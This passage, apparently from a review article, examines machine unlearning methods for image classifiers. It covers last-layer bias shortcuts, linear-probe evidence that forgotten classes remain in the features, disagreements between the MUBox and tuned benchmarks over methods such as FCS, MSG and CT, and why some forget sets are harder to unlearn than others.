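| *CoUn* | Trucks, from CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Kim and colleagues | 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 9.9% |
| *SUPREME* | One person at a time, from Pins faces (ResNet-18) | 29.2% |
| *An Illusion of Unlearning?* | One class, from CIFAR-10 | 47.7% |
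| Di and colleagues | One class, from CIFAR-10 | 60.4% |

Three of the five studies used CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, so the data and the network can't explain all of the spread in results. The amount of fine-tuning probably matters. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned for about a quarter as long as they retrained, and Di and colleagues for about a twelfth. Fine-tuning can match retraining on class removal, as it did in *CoUn*, but the result depends on the settings.

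### How the last layer can suppress a class

*CoUn* attributes its result to low entanglement between the removed class and the retained data. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* similarly describes images of one class as forming a tight cluster inside the network, and a random forget set as scattered among retained images that resemble it.

Fang and colleagues studied features, the list of numbers that a network computes from an image just before its last layer. They found the few directions in which the retained images' features vary most, then measured how well those directions alone could reconstruct each image's features. In the original model, the reconstruction errors were similar for retained and forgotten images. In a model retrained without the forgotten class, they clearly differed. The two groups were less distinct when the forget set consisted of individual examples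 from classes that stayed in the training data.

A network can stop predicting a class without changing its features at all. The last layer takes the features φ(x) of an image x and computes a score for each class k:

score_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

The model predicts the class with the highest score. The weights w_k measure how well the features match class k. The layer adds the same bias b_k to the score of class k for every image, so if b_k is low enough, the model never predicts class k.

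*Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning* introduces a deliberately crude method called BiasShift, which subtracts a constant from the removed class's bias and changes nothing else. Subtracting 15 from that bias in a CIFAR-10 model cut accuracy on the removed class from 93.2% to 0%. Accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 95.5% to 96.1%, because the model could no longer mistake their images for the removed class. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the method also cut accuracy on the removed class to 0% without lowering accuracy on the remaining classes. BiasShift therefore scores very well on the usual measures of class removal, even though the network keeps every feature it learned from the removed images.

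This shortcut doesn't work for random forgetting. A random tenth of CIFAR-10 contains about 500 of its 5,000 training images of trucks. Lowering the bias for "truck" enough to affect those 500 would also affect the other 4,500 or so, which the model should still recognise.

Ordinary training on the retain set lowers the missing class's bias too. Suppose the model gives class k the probability p_k on a training image whose correct class is y. The derivative of the usual training loss with respect to each bias is

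∂L/∂b_k = p_k − 1 if k = y, and p_k otherwise

Gradient descent moves each bias against its derivative, so it raises the bias of the correct class and lowers all the others. If the retain set contains no trucks, "truck" is never the correct class and its bias falls at every step. Other parts of the training procedure can change the exact updates, but the paper found unusually low biases for the missing classes in both fine-tuned and retrained models.

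The formula may also explain why fine-tuning gives such different results. Each downward step in the bias is proportional to p_k, and a well-trained model assigns "truck" almost no probability for a retained picture of a frog. The bias therefore falls slowly, and a short run may end before it is low enough. None of the studies in the table tested this explanation.

The paper also warns of a privacy risk, since anyone who can read the last layer can identify the removed class from its unusually low bias. The concern is reasonable, but the same information can be read from a retrained model, so a low bias alone doesn't depart from the standard set by retraining. The paper proposes two methods that keep the biases closer together. Both freeze all the layers that compute features, so they make the removal less visible without removing any more of what those layers learned.

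### What remains in the features

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* uses a linear probe to find out what unlearning leaves behind. The experimenters freeze a model's features, train a new last layer on all the data, including the removed class, and measure how well the model now recognises that class. If the features still distinguish the class from the others, the new layer can learn to recognise it. The table gives the results on held-out CIFAR-10 images after one class was removed.

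| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | Accuracy with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Retrained | 0% | 77.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 47.7% | 89.7% |
| Random Label | 0% | 92.5% |
| SalUn | 0% | 92.6% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% |
| NegGrad+ | 0% | 67.1% |

NegGrad+ raises the error on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set. NegGrad+, Random Label, SalUn and SCRUB all reached 0% accuracy on the forgotten class with the model's own last layer. With a new last layer, the models from Random Label and SalUn recognised the class almost as well as the original model did.

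The paper then applied the same methods to the last layer alone, so the features could not change. For most methods and datasets, the accuracies were about as good as when the methods could change the whole network, and sometimes better. Fine-tuning only the last layer brought accuracy on the removed CIFAR-10 class to 0%, while fine-tuning the whole network left it at 47.7%.

The explanation relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in training. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for the class point toward that average. The paper proves that if this pattern holds exactly and the averages stay fixed, unlearning a class by raising the error on it reverses the direction of its weights. Images of the class stay in their cluster, but the last layer now gives the class its lowest scores on those images. Measurements on real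 models partly agreed with this result. The weights of the removed class moved out of line with its average, while those of the other classes stayed mostly aligned with theirs.

High accuracy with a new last layer doesn't prove that a model remembers the removed images. The retrained model reached 77.4% without training on them, because features learned from cars and ships also help to distinguish trucks. Random Label and SalUn left more information about the class than retraining did, scoring about 15 points higher, while SCRUB and NegGrad+ left less. Random Label didn't show this excess on CIFAR-100, where it reached 79.0% on the one removed class and the retrained model reached 85.2%.

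As a remedy, the paper proposes tying the last layer's weights to the average features of each class, so that an unlearning method can't change one without changing the other. One version reduced the new-layer accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 31.2%, which is 46 points below the retrained model. The paper counts this as an improvement. It could be one for someone who wants to remove a harmful capability, but under the standard definition of unlearning, the result should match the retrained model. The same version still recognised 12.9% of the removed class with its own last layer, whereas a retrained model recognises none.

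The usual membership inference attacks would not reveal any of this. In the class-removal experiment by Di and colleagues, an attack separated forgotten images from test images with 99.4% accuracy even on the retrained model, because the removed class looks different from the others. *SUPREME* reports that when a class was removed, every method's attack score was within 0.05 of the retrained model's, even though the forget accuracy of one method, UNSIR, was 89 points above the retrained model's.

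### Random classes and related classes

Kim and colleagues studied features on a much larger scale. They removed 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, and compared nine unlearning methods with retraining. Because earlier papers gave no settings for removing so many classes, they searched for the best learning rate and number of training passes for each method.

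Each method received two scores, both with an ideal value of 1. The output score multiplies four terms, each equal to one minus an accuracy gap. The four gaps are for the training and test images of the removed and retained classes. The feature score measures how closely the unlearned model's features match the retrained model's on three other image collections, which include household objects and bird species. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index of how similarly two models arrange the same images, and the gap in accuracy when each image takes the majority label of its five nearest neighbours in feature space.

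Some methods failed even when judged only by their outputs. SalUn and Random Label had scored well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet their output scores were 0.15 and 0.12, and their accuracy on the retained training images fell below 20%. Three other methods had high output scores. Pseudo Labeling (PL), which trains the model to give each forgotten image its next most likely label among the remaining classes, scored 0.94. DUCK, which moves the features of forgotten images towards the nearest wrong class, scored 0.96. Contrastive Unlearning (CU), which pushes forgotten and retained images apart in feature space, scored 0.92.

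The feature scores were less encouraging. All nine methods produced features more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's. PL scored 0.84, DUCK 0.85 and CU 0.78. The paper gives no feature score for the original model, but its figures and formula imply about 0.81. Only PL and DUCK therefore did clearly better than the unchanged model, and the margins were small.

Choosing the classes at random makes this a weak test. The original and retrained models were already 88% similar by CKA, probably because ImageNet contains many related classes. If one breed of dog is removed, for example, the retrained model can learn nearly the same features from the dozens of breeds that remain. A method can then come close to the retrained model without changing the features at all.

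Kim and colleagues therefore designed a harder version, in which the removed classes all resemble the images used for the feature test. They averaged the features of each ImageNet class, compared these averages with those of the classes in a test collection, such as the bird collection, and removed the 100 most similar ImageNet classes. The retain set then contains few close substitutes, so the retrained model has to learn different features and becomes less similar to the original.

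CU kept a reasonably good output score under this harder test, but its feature score fell. PL and DUCK looked stable with 100 classes removed. With 200 and 300 removed, their output scores hardly changed but their feature scores declined, because the retrained model differed more from the original and the models they produced did not change to match it. All of these tests are class-wise forgetting on the same dataset with the same network. Changing only which classes were removed, and how many, exposed weaknesses that had not appeared when the classes were chosen at random.

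How much this matters depends on what people can do with the model. Someone who sees only its answers will never get the removed label, but someone who has the model itself can train a new last layer on its features, which is common practice. Kim and colleagues restrict their method to whole classes because removing a single image is unlikely to change the features enough for CKA to detect.

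## How competition methods fared in a benchmark with several scenarios

Kim and colleagues varied which classes they removed and how many. Li and colleagues also varied the rule for choosing the forget set. Their May 2025 benchmark, *MUBox*, tests 23 unlearning methods in six scenarios, using 11 measures. The reported results are for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The methods include FCS, MSG and CT from the NeurIPS competition, the noise-injection entry that placed seventh, and published methods such as SCRUB and SalUn. Li and colleagues conclude that even competition winners do not work consistently across scenarios.

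Random, partial-class and class-wise forgetting are the scenarios most relevant to that claim. Random and partial-class forgetting each remove 1,000 images, so any difference between their results comes from how the images were chosen. Class-wise forgetting removes 5,000, so it differs in size as well as selection. The benchmark also covers forget sets ranked by loss and sets of poisoned images.

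### FCS does too little

FCS, the winner of the competition, gave opposite results on two of these tasks.

| Model | Forget accuracy, whole class | Gap to retraining | Forget accuracy, random images | Gap to retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 0 | 90.1% | 0 |
| Original, unchanged | 100% | +100 | 100% | +9.9 |
| FCS | 0% | 0 | 99.9% | +9.8 |

FCS matched the retrained model's forget accuracy exactly when the forget set was a whole class, but it hardly changed the model's answers when the forget set was 1,000 random images. The original model got none of those images wrong, the FCS model got about one wrong, and the retrained model got 99 wrong.

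Part of the explanation may be that FCS makes more erasing updates when the forget set is larger. According to Triantafillou and colleagues, both of its erase steps work through the forget set in batches, so with the same batch size, a forget set of 5,000 images gets five times as many of these updates as one of 1,000. Repair also works against forgetting only in the random case, where about 4,900 images of each class remain in the retain set.

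But those remaining images can't explain the whole result, because the retrained model learned from the same retain set and still missed 99 of the forgotten images. An FCS model that misses only one has probably kept something it learned from the forgotten images themselves.

Shibata and colleagues tuned the repair phase of FCS and brought its forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 close to the retrained model's, with a forget set about the same size as the benchmark's. So FCS can change the model's answers on this dataset, and the benchmark's settings are probably why it did almost nothing there. FCS failed to match retraining in both studies, but in Shibata and colleagues' study the difference showed only in its confidence values.

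Its success on the whole class is weaker evidence than the gap of zero suggests, since even BiasShift reaches 0% on a removed class.

### MSG and CT damage the model

MSG and CT had the opposite problem: they lost accuracy in every scenario. After random forgetting, test accuracy was about 84% for MSG and about 66% for CT, compared with 93% for retraining.

The same 84% accuracy would have nearly matched the retrained model after class removal, where retraining gives 84.15%. After random forgetting, it means the unlearned model has lost nine points of accuracy on images unrelated to the deletion request.

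Neither method scales its erase phase to the size of the request. Whether someone wants to remove one image or 5,000, CT transposes every convolutional grid and MSG resets 30% of the convolutional weights. Retraining without 1,000 of the 50,000 images hardly affects test accuracy, so the repair phase has to undo nearly all of the damage from erasing.

The repair phases were designed for a much shorter training run. The original face model in the competition trained for 30 passes through its data, and MSG's repair took about five, or a sixth as many. Cadet and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 182 passes, so five passes of repair would be less than 3% of the training. If the number of passes needed for repair grows with the number needed for training, a repair phase long enough for the face model would be much too short for CIFAR-10. Too little repair would also explain why CT,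 which disturbs every convolutional grid, lost more accuracy than MSG.

### Why one average can hide both failures

An average gap does not distinguish between the two failures. *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a study of which forget sets are hardest to unlearn, gives a clear example with two methods applied to another ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The forget set was a random 1% of the training data. The methods were fine-tuning and EU-k, which resets the network's last few layers and trains only those on the retain set.

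| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 94.15% | 99.96% | 93.17% | 12.89% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned | 91.07% | 94.52% | 88.53% | 14.40% | 3.67 |
| EU-k | 98.40% | 97.79% | 90.58% | 5.60% | 4.07 |

Fine-tuning and EU-k have similar average gaps, but their errors differ. Fine-tuning lost about five points of accuracy on both the retain set and the test images. Its accuracy on the forget set also fell below the retrained model's, probably because it had become a worse classifier in general. EU-k did less damage, but its accuracy on the forget set was four points higher than a retrained model's.

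A model that has forgotten too little needs stronger or longer erasing, but that would make a damaged model worse. The sign of the forget-accuracy gap helps distinguish these two failures if test accuracy is also reported. A gap of −3 points with normal test accuracy suggests that the erasing was too strong on the forget set in particular. The same gap with test accuracy down by five points suggests general damage.

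A method can also show both failures at once. EU-k's test accuracy was 2.6 points below retraining even though it had forgotten too little.

### Membership measures disagree

Li and colleagues used five membership measures, which don't agree on how well a method has worked. For the attack that looks only at whether the model's answer is correct, the score is

share labelled "unseen" = 100% − forget accuracy

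This adds nothing to forget accuracy. The retrained model's score after random forgetting is 9.9%, and FCS's is about 0.1%.

Damage to the model can raise this score. A CT model that gets a third of the test images wrong probably gets about a third of the forgotten images wrong too. The attack would then label about a third of the forget set "unseen", more than three times the share for the retrained model. If a higher score were taken to mean better forgetting, CT would rank above retraining because it had become bad at the task.

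Other attacks use the model's confidence, which can change while its answers stay the same. A model may classify a forgotten image of a truck correctly with 99% confidence before unlearning and 70% after. An attack based on correctness gives the same result both times, but one based on confidence might not. The reverse can happen when a small change in confidence moves an image across the boundary between two classes.

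In *Challenging Forgets*, whether fine-tuning or EU-k looks better also depends on the measure. Fine-tuning's membership score was 1.5 points from the retrained model's, while EU-k's was more than seven points away. But EU-k was closer to the retrained model on test accuracy.

Using five measures guards against relying on a misleading one. But all five are average-case attacks, so a method that passes may still have left traces of particular images, which makes failing the benchmark stronger evidence than passing it.

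### A larger forget set can expose damage

When Shibata and colleagues removed fewer faces, PRMQ fell from first to last, which shows that the size of the forget set can matter as much as the rule used to choose it.

Kim and colleagues instead doubled the number of ImageNet classes to remove, from 100 to 200. The table gives accuracy on the training images of the removed and kept classes. Gradient ascent, the simplest method here, trains the model to increase its error on the forget set.

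| Method | Removed classes (100) | Kept classes (100) | Removed classes (200) | Kept classes (200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 76.0% | 0% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9% | 79.5% | 11.7% | 80.7% |
| Pseudo Labeling | 1.0% | 79.5% | 1.2% | 80.2% |
| Random Label | 6.3% | 14.3% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

With the larger forget set, gradient ascent left the model recognising almost nothing, even though its forget accuracy improved from 1.5% to 0.1%. Random Label showed the same pattern less severely, while Fine-tuning and Pseudo Labeling hardly changed.

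Unlearning methods can easily stop a model from predicting the removed classes, but some also make it much less accurate on the classes it keeps. With 100 classes removed, SalUn recognised only 19.1% of held-out images from the kept classes and SCRUB 65.7%, compared with 75.6% for retraining.

### What the benchmark's limits leave standing

The most serious limitation is that Li and colleagues ran every method with the settings from its original source. The competition entries' settings came from the face task and its time limit, whereas SalUn had already done well on CIFAR-10 before the benchmark. This biases the benchmark against the competition entries, while the organisers' own comparison was biased in their favour.

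The organisers' light tuning on FEMNIST suggests how badly the settings may have fitted. They found no good settings for FCS. For MSG, CFW, PRMQ and the sixth-placed entry, at least one of the best values was at the edge of the range they tried, so a better value may lie outside it and the face settings may be far from right. PRMQ, for example, did best with the longest repair they tried, 4.2 passes instead of 3.2.

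Cadet and colleagues criticise comparing methods at their default settings, because this can make a method look less competitive than it is. When they searched for better settings for random forgetting, using the same dataset and type of network, MSG's test accuracy was about four points below retraining and CT's about six. The benchmark therefore can't show that MSG or CT inevitably ruins a model, or rank methods by what they can achieve.

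The benchmark results suggest that an operator who downloads a winning entry and runs it unchanged on another dataset may get a model that has forgotten almost nothing or one that has lost a quarter of its accuracy. FCS also provides evidence about the effect of the scenario, because with the same settings, dataset and network it reached the target for a whole class but missed it for random images. CIFAR-10 alone therefore can't explain its failure on random images, but the difference in size between the two forget sets might.

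The choice of class is a smaller concern. By default the benchmark removes class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is airplanes. *CoUn* removed trucks and found that all the methods it compared came close to retraining, so airplanes aren't the only class that is easy to remove. The choice may matter more when only part of a class is forgotten. The retrained model in the benchmark still recognised 93.4% of the removed images from its chosen class, while the one in *CoUn* recognised 97.4% of the trucks in a random forget set. If the target for forgetting part of the truck class were near that figure, an unchanged model would miss it by less than three points instead of 6.6. Removing part of each class in turn would show how much the choice matters.

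Li and colleagues also don't report how much their results vary between repeated runs. *Challenging Forgets* gives a rough idea of how large this variation can be. Its retrained models varied by about 0.7 points in forget accuracy and 0.15 in test accuracy. Unlearned models varied more. Those produced by fine-tuning varied by 2.7 points in forget accuracy and 1.7 in test accuracy, and by 5.8 in test accuracy when the forget set was chosen to be especially hard to unlearn. The 9.8-point gap for FCS and the 27-point loss for CT are too large to be ordinary variation, and MSG's nine-point loss probably is too. Methods that differ by two or three points could easily change order in a second run.

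## Benchmarks that tune every method reach a different ranking

Tuning can change how the competition entries rank. In a benchmark first posted in October 2024, Cadet and colleagues tuned each of 18 methods on every dataset and network they used. MSG came first and CT close behind, although both had badly damaged the model when Li and colleagues ran them with their original settings. FCS, the competition winner, finished in the middle.

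### How the search and the ranking worked

The 18 methods were seven competition entries, eight published methods and three simple baselines. Cadet and colleagues tested them on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes, each with a tenth as many images as a CIFAR-10 class), MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and UTKFace (faces sorted into five age groups). They used a ResNet-18 for all five datasets and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, for all but UTKFace, giving nine combinations of dataset and model. The forget set was always a uniform random 10% of the training images.

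For each method and combination, they ran three searches of 100 trials. Each search tried to minimise

(|retain gap| + |forget gap| + |validation gap|) / 3 + |2a − 1|

Each gap is a difference in accuracy from the retrained model. The variable a is the accuracy of an average membership inference attack that tries to tell the forget set from validation images. If the attack does no better than chance, a = 0.5 and the last term is zero. They then ran the best settings on ten original models with different random starting weights, bringing the total to 50,220 unlearning runs.

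They ranked the methods on two measures. Retention deviation divides the unlearned model's retain, forget and test accuracies by the retrained model's, then adds up how far each ratio is from one, so zero is ideal. Indiscernibility is 1 − |2a − 1|, computed with test images instead of validation images, and it equals one when the attack performs at chance.

Ranking by raw scores would place one method above another even if its lead was trivial. Cadet and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm that joins the methods with the closest scores until three groups remain: best, average and worst. A method's rank depends on how often it fell in the best group. They also counted how often no other method equalled or beat a given method on both measures at once.

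| Method | In best group, retention deviation (of 9) | In best group, indiscernibility (of 9) | Undominated (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSG | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| CT | 7 | 9 | 3 |
| CFW | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| PRMQ | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| FCS | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| SCRUB | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Plain fine-tuning, which continues training the model on the retain set, tied with MSG on retention deviation. It is hard to beat when its learning rate and training length are tuned over 300 trials, so a win over untuned fine-tuning is weak evidence that an unlearning method works well.

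FCS ranks low partly because of its results on the transformer, TinyViT. On ResNet-18, FCS and MSG had the same record on retention deviation, with four results in the best group and one in the average group. On TinyViT, MSG was in the best group all four times and FCS only twice.

Cadet and colleagues also ran the per-example attack U-LiRA against the top-ranked methods on CIFAR-10, using 640 models, and report that MSG and CT resisted it. This result averages over images, and they separately found that some forgotten images stayed detectable after most methods.

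### What the groups hide

MSG's one result outside the best group was a serious failure. It came on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18.

| Model | Retain accuracy | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Retention deviation | Indiscernibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 100% | 55% | 55% | 0 | 0.99 |
| Original, unchanged | 98% | 98% | 56% | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| FCS | 98% | 54% | 55% | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| CT | 99% | 53% | 53% | 0.07 | 0.99 |
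| MSG | 91% | 38% | 38% | 0.71 | 1.00 |

MSG lowered the model's test accuracy by 17 points and left it almost as far from a retrained model, by this measure, as the unchanged original was. Of the 15 methods that produced usable models, only gradient ascent did worse. But gradient ascent's deviation of 1.61 was so far from the rest that it formed the worst group by itself, which left MSG classed as average.

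MSG also had a perfect indiscernibility score on the same task, because its model was equally bad at forgotten images and test images. The attack compares the two within one model, so damage that affects both alike doesn't lower the score.

The grouping can also overrate a method that does nothing. Influence Unlearning estimates how the weights would differ without the forget set and adjusts them in one step. On the UTKFace images, its forget accuracy stayed at 100%, compared with 75% for the retrained model, and its retention deviation was 0.35, the same as the unchanged model's. The published counts imply that this result still fell in the best group because two other methods did so much worse. On MNIST, by contrast, a deviation of about 0.01 was enough to put the seventh-placed competition entry in the average group.

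MSG therefore earned first place by being near the top in almost every setting, although at least one other method dominated it in each. It may not always fail on CIFAR-100, since with TinyViT it reached 56% test accuracy there, against 60% for retraining. But an operator who chose MSG for its rank and used it on a ResNet-18 with 100 classes would have ended up with a much worse model than one who chose FCS.

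### Why the two benchmarks disagree about MSG and CT

Both benchmarks include random forgetting on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and their results there differ less than their rankings suggest. MSG lost about four points of test accuracy with tuning and nine without, while CT lost about six with tuning and 27 without. The counts by Cadet and colleagues also imply that CT was in their worst group for this combination of dataset and model. Its high overall rank comes from the other eight combinations.

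Tuning is the most likely reason for the rest of the difference. With the competition settings, MSG and CT each took a little over 2% of the time needed for retraining. After tuning, MSG took about 15% and CT about 6%. Those times come from different machines and training procedures, but they fit the idea that the competition settings made the repair phase too short for CIFAR-10.

Running time doesn't explain why FCS's forget accuracy went from nearly ten points above the retrained model's to one point below, because FCS took about 4% of retraining time in both benchmarks. The change may be due to other settings, such as the learning rate, or to the larger forget set, since Cadet and colleagues removed 4,250 images and Li and colleagues removed 1,000.

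Researchers in neighbouring fields have shown that settings can determine which method wins a comparison. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, on a model that answers questions about images. RMU won clearly at a learning rate of 0.00001, where KL Min seemed to do nothing, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. For networks that classify the nodes of a graph, *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* (2024) reports 100 trials per method in each setting, and results varied drastically between trials for all but one of the existing methods.

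The dataset can't explain the difference on CIFAR-10, but the choice of datasets does affect the overall ranking, because two of the five hardly test unlearning. On MNIST, for example, the original model already has a retention deviation of 0.01 before any unlearning.

The original models may matter more. Cadet and colleagues started from a CIFAR-10 model that correctly classified 96% of the retain set and 85% of the test images, while their retrained model reached 100% and 87%. MSG's result was therefore only two points below that of the model it started from. A long repair phase may have helped there partly by completing the original model's ordinary training. The original model used by Li and colleagues already classified its whole training set correctly, so it had no such room for improvement.

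Using different measures can change the verdict on a method, as MSG's "average" result at 38% accuracy shows, but it can't change the test accuracy, which both groups report. Differences in code could change the accuracy. Each group ran the entries in its own framework, and Triantafillou and colleagues had failed to reproduce the entry that included CT.

To separate these explanations, an experiment could run both groups' code on the same original models and the same CIFAR-10 forget set, using each entry's original settings and then tuned ones. If CT lost about 27 points with the original settings and about six with the tuned ones in both versions of the code, tuning would be the cause. If the loss depended on which group's code was used, the cause would be the implementation. Repeating the runs from a less thoroughly trained original model would test the effect of the starting point.

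Neither benchmark shows whether settings that work well in one scenario also work well in another. The experimenters could test this by freezing the settings after tuning and changing only the forget set, using in turn a smaller random sample, part of a class and a whole class.

### Who can tune without a retrained model

The evidence that MSG and CT rank high comes only from tests of forgetting a random 10% of the data. Cadet and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to forgetting whole classes, data that is especially difficult or other amounts of data, or to repeated deletions. They also suggest that random forgetting represents real deletion requests well, which is doubtful if, as Shrishak notes, some people are more likely than others to request deletion.

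Three of the four terms their search minimised measure the distance to a retrained model, which an operator would not have. The ranking therefore compares what each method can do when a retrained model is available to guide the tuning. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) relies on the same kind of tuning, and concedes that a model's owner might find it hard to adapt the settings to each forget set in practice.

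An operator who instead tunes once on a practice problem and keeps the settings may get poor results. *UnAct* (2026) reports tests of SSD, a method that shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set than to other data. The best threshold for "far more" was 8 on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100. When the experimenters carried SSD's settings from one dataset to another, the gap in retain accuracy and the remaining forget accuracy added up to as much as 32 points.

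For whole-class forgetting, *UnAct* proposes a way to choose settings without retraining. It keeps only the settings that bring forget accuracy to zero, then picks the one with the highest retain accuracy.

The results of Cadet and colleagues suggest a similar rule for random forgetting: an operator could aim for equal accuracy on forgotten and held-out images. In all nine combinations, the retrained model's forget accuracy was within about one point of its test accuracy, because a random sample of training images resembles the test images. Equal accuracy isn't enough, since MSG scored 38% on both, so the rule would also need a check for damage. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026), which describes tuning without a retrained model, uses high retain accuracy as such a check, because large image classifiers usually fit their retained data well both before and after retraining.

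These rules fail when the forget set is neither a whole class nor a random sample. On the competition's face images, the retrained model's forget accuracy was about ten points below its test accuracy. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, the difference was 25 points for the CIFAR-10 images with the highest loss. An operator who aimed for equal accuracy would miss the target by those amounts. So tuning without retraining is easiest in the two scenarios that researchers test most. It may also be possible when the goal is to remove an attack, since *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories* tunes for validation accuracy on both the data the attack affected and the rest.

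Researchers also disagree about how much tuning is fair. Cadet and colleagues gave every method 100 trials, which probably favours a simple method such as CT, because 100 trials cover two or three settings much more thoroughly than six. The November 2026 paper *Learning with Unlearning* lists 12 combinations of settings for fine-tuning and 36 for each of two other methods. It also describes choosing settings separately for each type of deletion. This shows each method near its best in every scenario, but not how it would perform if an operator kept the same settings for a different kind of request.

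### Whether rankings carry over to vision transformers

Most of the results so far come from convolutional networks, which process an image by combining small neighbouring patches. A vision transformer can relate any part of an image to any other from the first layer. In tests by Cadet and colleagues, switching to the vision transformer TinyViT moved CFW from fifth place to joint first on retention deviation, while MSG stayed near the top on both networks.

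*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, February 2026) compared fine-tuning, a variant of fine-tuning that pushes weights towards zero, gradient ascent, NegGrad+ and SalUn on larger transformers. It included no competition entries, so its results don't show whether MSG would keep its rank. CT, which transposes convolutional weights, would have few to change in a standard transformer.

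Zhao and colleagues used three networks: ViT, which relates all parts of an image to each other; Swin, which does so within small windows that shift from layer to layer; and DINOv2, which learned its features from unlabelled images. Each forget set held 3,000 images: the 1,000 with the lowest estimated memorisation, 1,000 from the middle and the 1,000 with the highest. Exact memorisation scores require training many models, so they used two estimates that need less computation. One is the model's average confidence in the correct label during training, and the other, holdout retraining, measures how much the model's output on an image changes after further training on held-out data.

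The main tests used a scheme called RUM, which runs each method on the low, middle and high groups in turn. RUM raised NegGrad+'s score on Swin-Tiny from 0.851 to 0.975. The forget sets suit RUM unusually well because they consist of the same three groups that it is designed to find.

The score, called ToW, subtracts each of the three accuracy gaps from one and multiplies the results, so the ideal score is one. The table gives ToW for CIFAR-100, first with the forget set chosen by confidence and then with it chosen by holdout retraining.

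| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Small | Swin-Tiny | DINOv2-Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.863 / 0.846 | 0.813 / 0.855 | 0.774 / 0.822 | 0.867 / 0.846 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.890 / 0.866 | 0.844 / 0.931 | 0.867 / 0.975 | 0.878 / 0.937 |
| SalUn | 0.665 / 0.696 | 0.923 / 0.903 | 0.835 / 0.870 | 0.747 / 0.831 |

On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ had the highest score on the ResNet-50 and in five of the six transformer tests, while SalUn rose from a distant last on the ResNet-50 to first or second on ViT-Small and Swin-Tiny. These results only partly support Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that rankings from convolutional networks do not transfer to transformers.

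The CIFAR-10 results are stronger evidence. With forget sets chosen by confidence, fine-tuning ranked first on a ResNet-18 (0.919), followed by NegGrad+ (0.880) and SalUn (0.859). The order reversed on ViT-Small, where fine-tuning scored 0.934, slightly below the 0.940 of an unchanged model.

Architecture may not be the cause, however. The transformers had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they could recognise most of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images without having trained on them. The retrained ViT-Small classified 94% of its forget set correctly and the retrained ResNet-18 only 50%, so the target accuracy for unlearning was very different on the two networks. Each method also ran with one fixed group of settings on each transformer, so a poor result could again reflect the settings.

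SalUn's rank depends on the measure as well. When Zhao and colleagues replaced forget accuracy with the share of the forget set that a membership inference attack labels "unseen", SalUn fell from first to last on ViT-Small with CIFAR-100 and the confidence-based forget set. SalUn's accuracy was fairly close to the retrained model's, but the attack labeled 81% of the forgotten images "unseen" for SalUn, compared with 43% for the retrained model, which had never seen them.

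Even the choice between the two memorisation estimates affected the result. Two comparisons on ViT-Small used the same dataset, number of images and settings. SalUn clearly beat NegGrad+ when confidence determined the forget set, by 0.923 to 0.844. When holdout retraining determined it, NegGrad+ was slightly ahead, by 0.931 to 0.903, but the difference was within the margin of error.

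## Why some forget sets are harder: theory and controlled experiments

Take 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and treat their mean as a very simple model. Deleting 10 of them at random typically moves the mean by about 0.03. Now suppose that the 10 deleted numbers all equal 3 and the other 90 average 0. The mean falls from 0.3 to 0, about nine times as far, although the request is the same size. In both cases

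old mean − new mean = (number deleted / number kept) × (mean of the deleted numbers − old mean)

The first factor is 1/9 in both cases. The second factor is small for a random sample, because the sample's mean is close to the mean of the whole list, but it is 2.7 for the ten 3s. This second factor has no upper limit. If the ten 3s were 300s instead, deleting them would move the mean by 30.

The old mean here corresponds to the original model and the new mean to the retrained one. The distance between them depends on both how unusual the deleted data is and how much of it there is.

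### When unlearning takes longer than retraining

*The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (Allouah, Kazdan and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to a broad class of models. Its main results assume that the training loss is strongly convex and smooth, which means the loss forms a bowl over the possible weights, with a single lowest point and curvature within fixed limits. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights meets these assumptions, but neural networks generally don't.

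Training then moves the weights downhill to the bottom of the bowl. Deleting data shifts the bottom, and unlearning means moving from the old bottom to the new one by training on the retain set. The method stops within a set distance of the new bottom and adds enough random noise to the weights to hide the remaining distance. This guarantees a fixed quality of forgetting, but the running time varies with the forget set. The NeurIPS competition instead fixed the time limit and let the quality vary.

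A mean can be calculated directly, but suppose someone used gradient descent instead, and each pass halved the distance to the new mean. The table shows how many passes it would take to get within 0.01 of it.

| Starting point | Distance from the new mean | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary starting value | 10 | 10 |
| Old mean, ten random numbers deleted | 0.03 | 2 |
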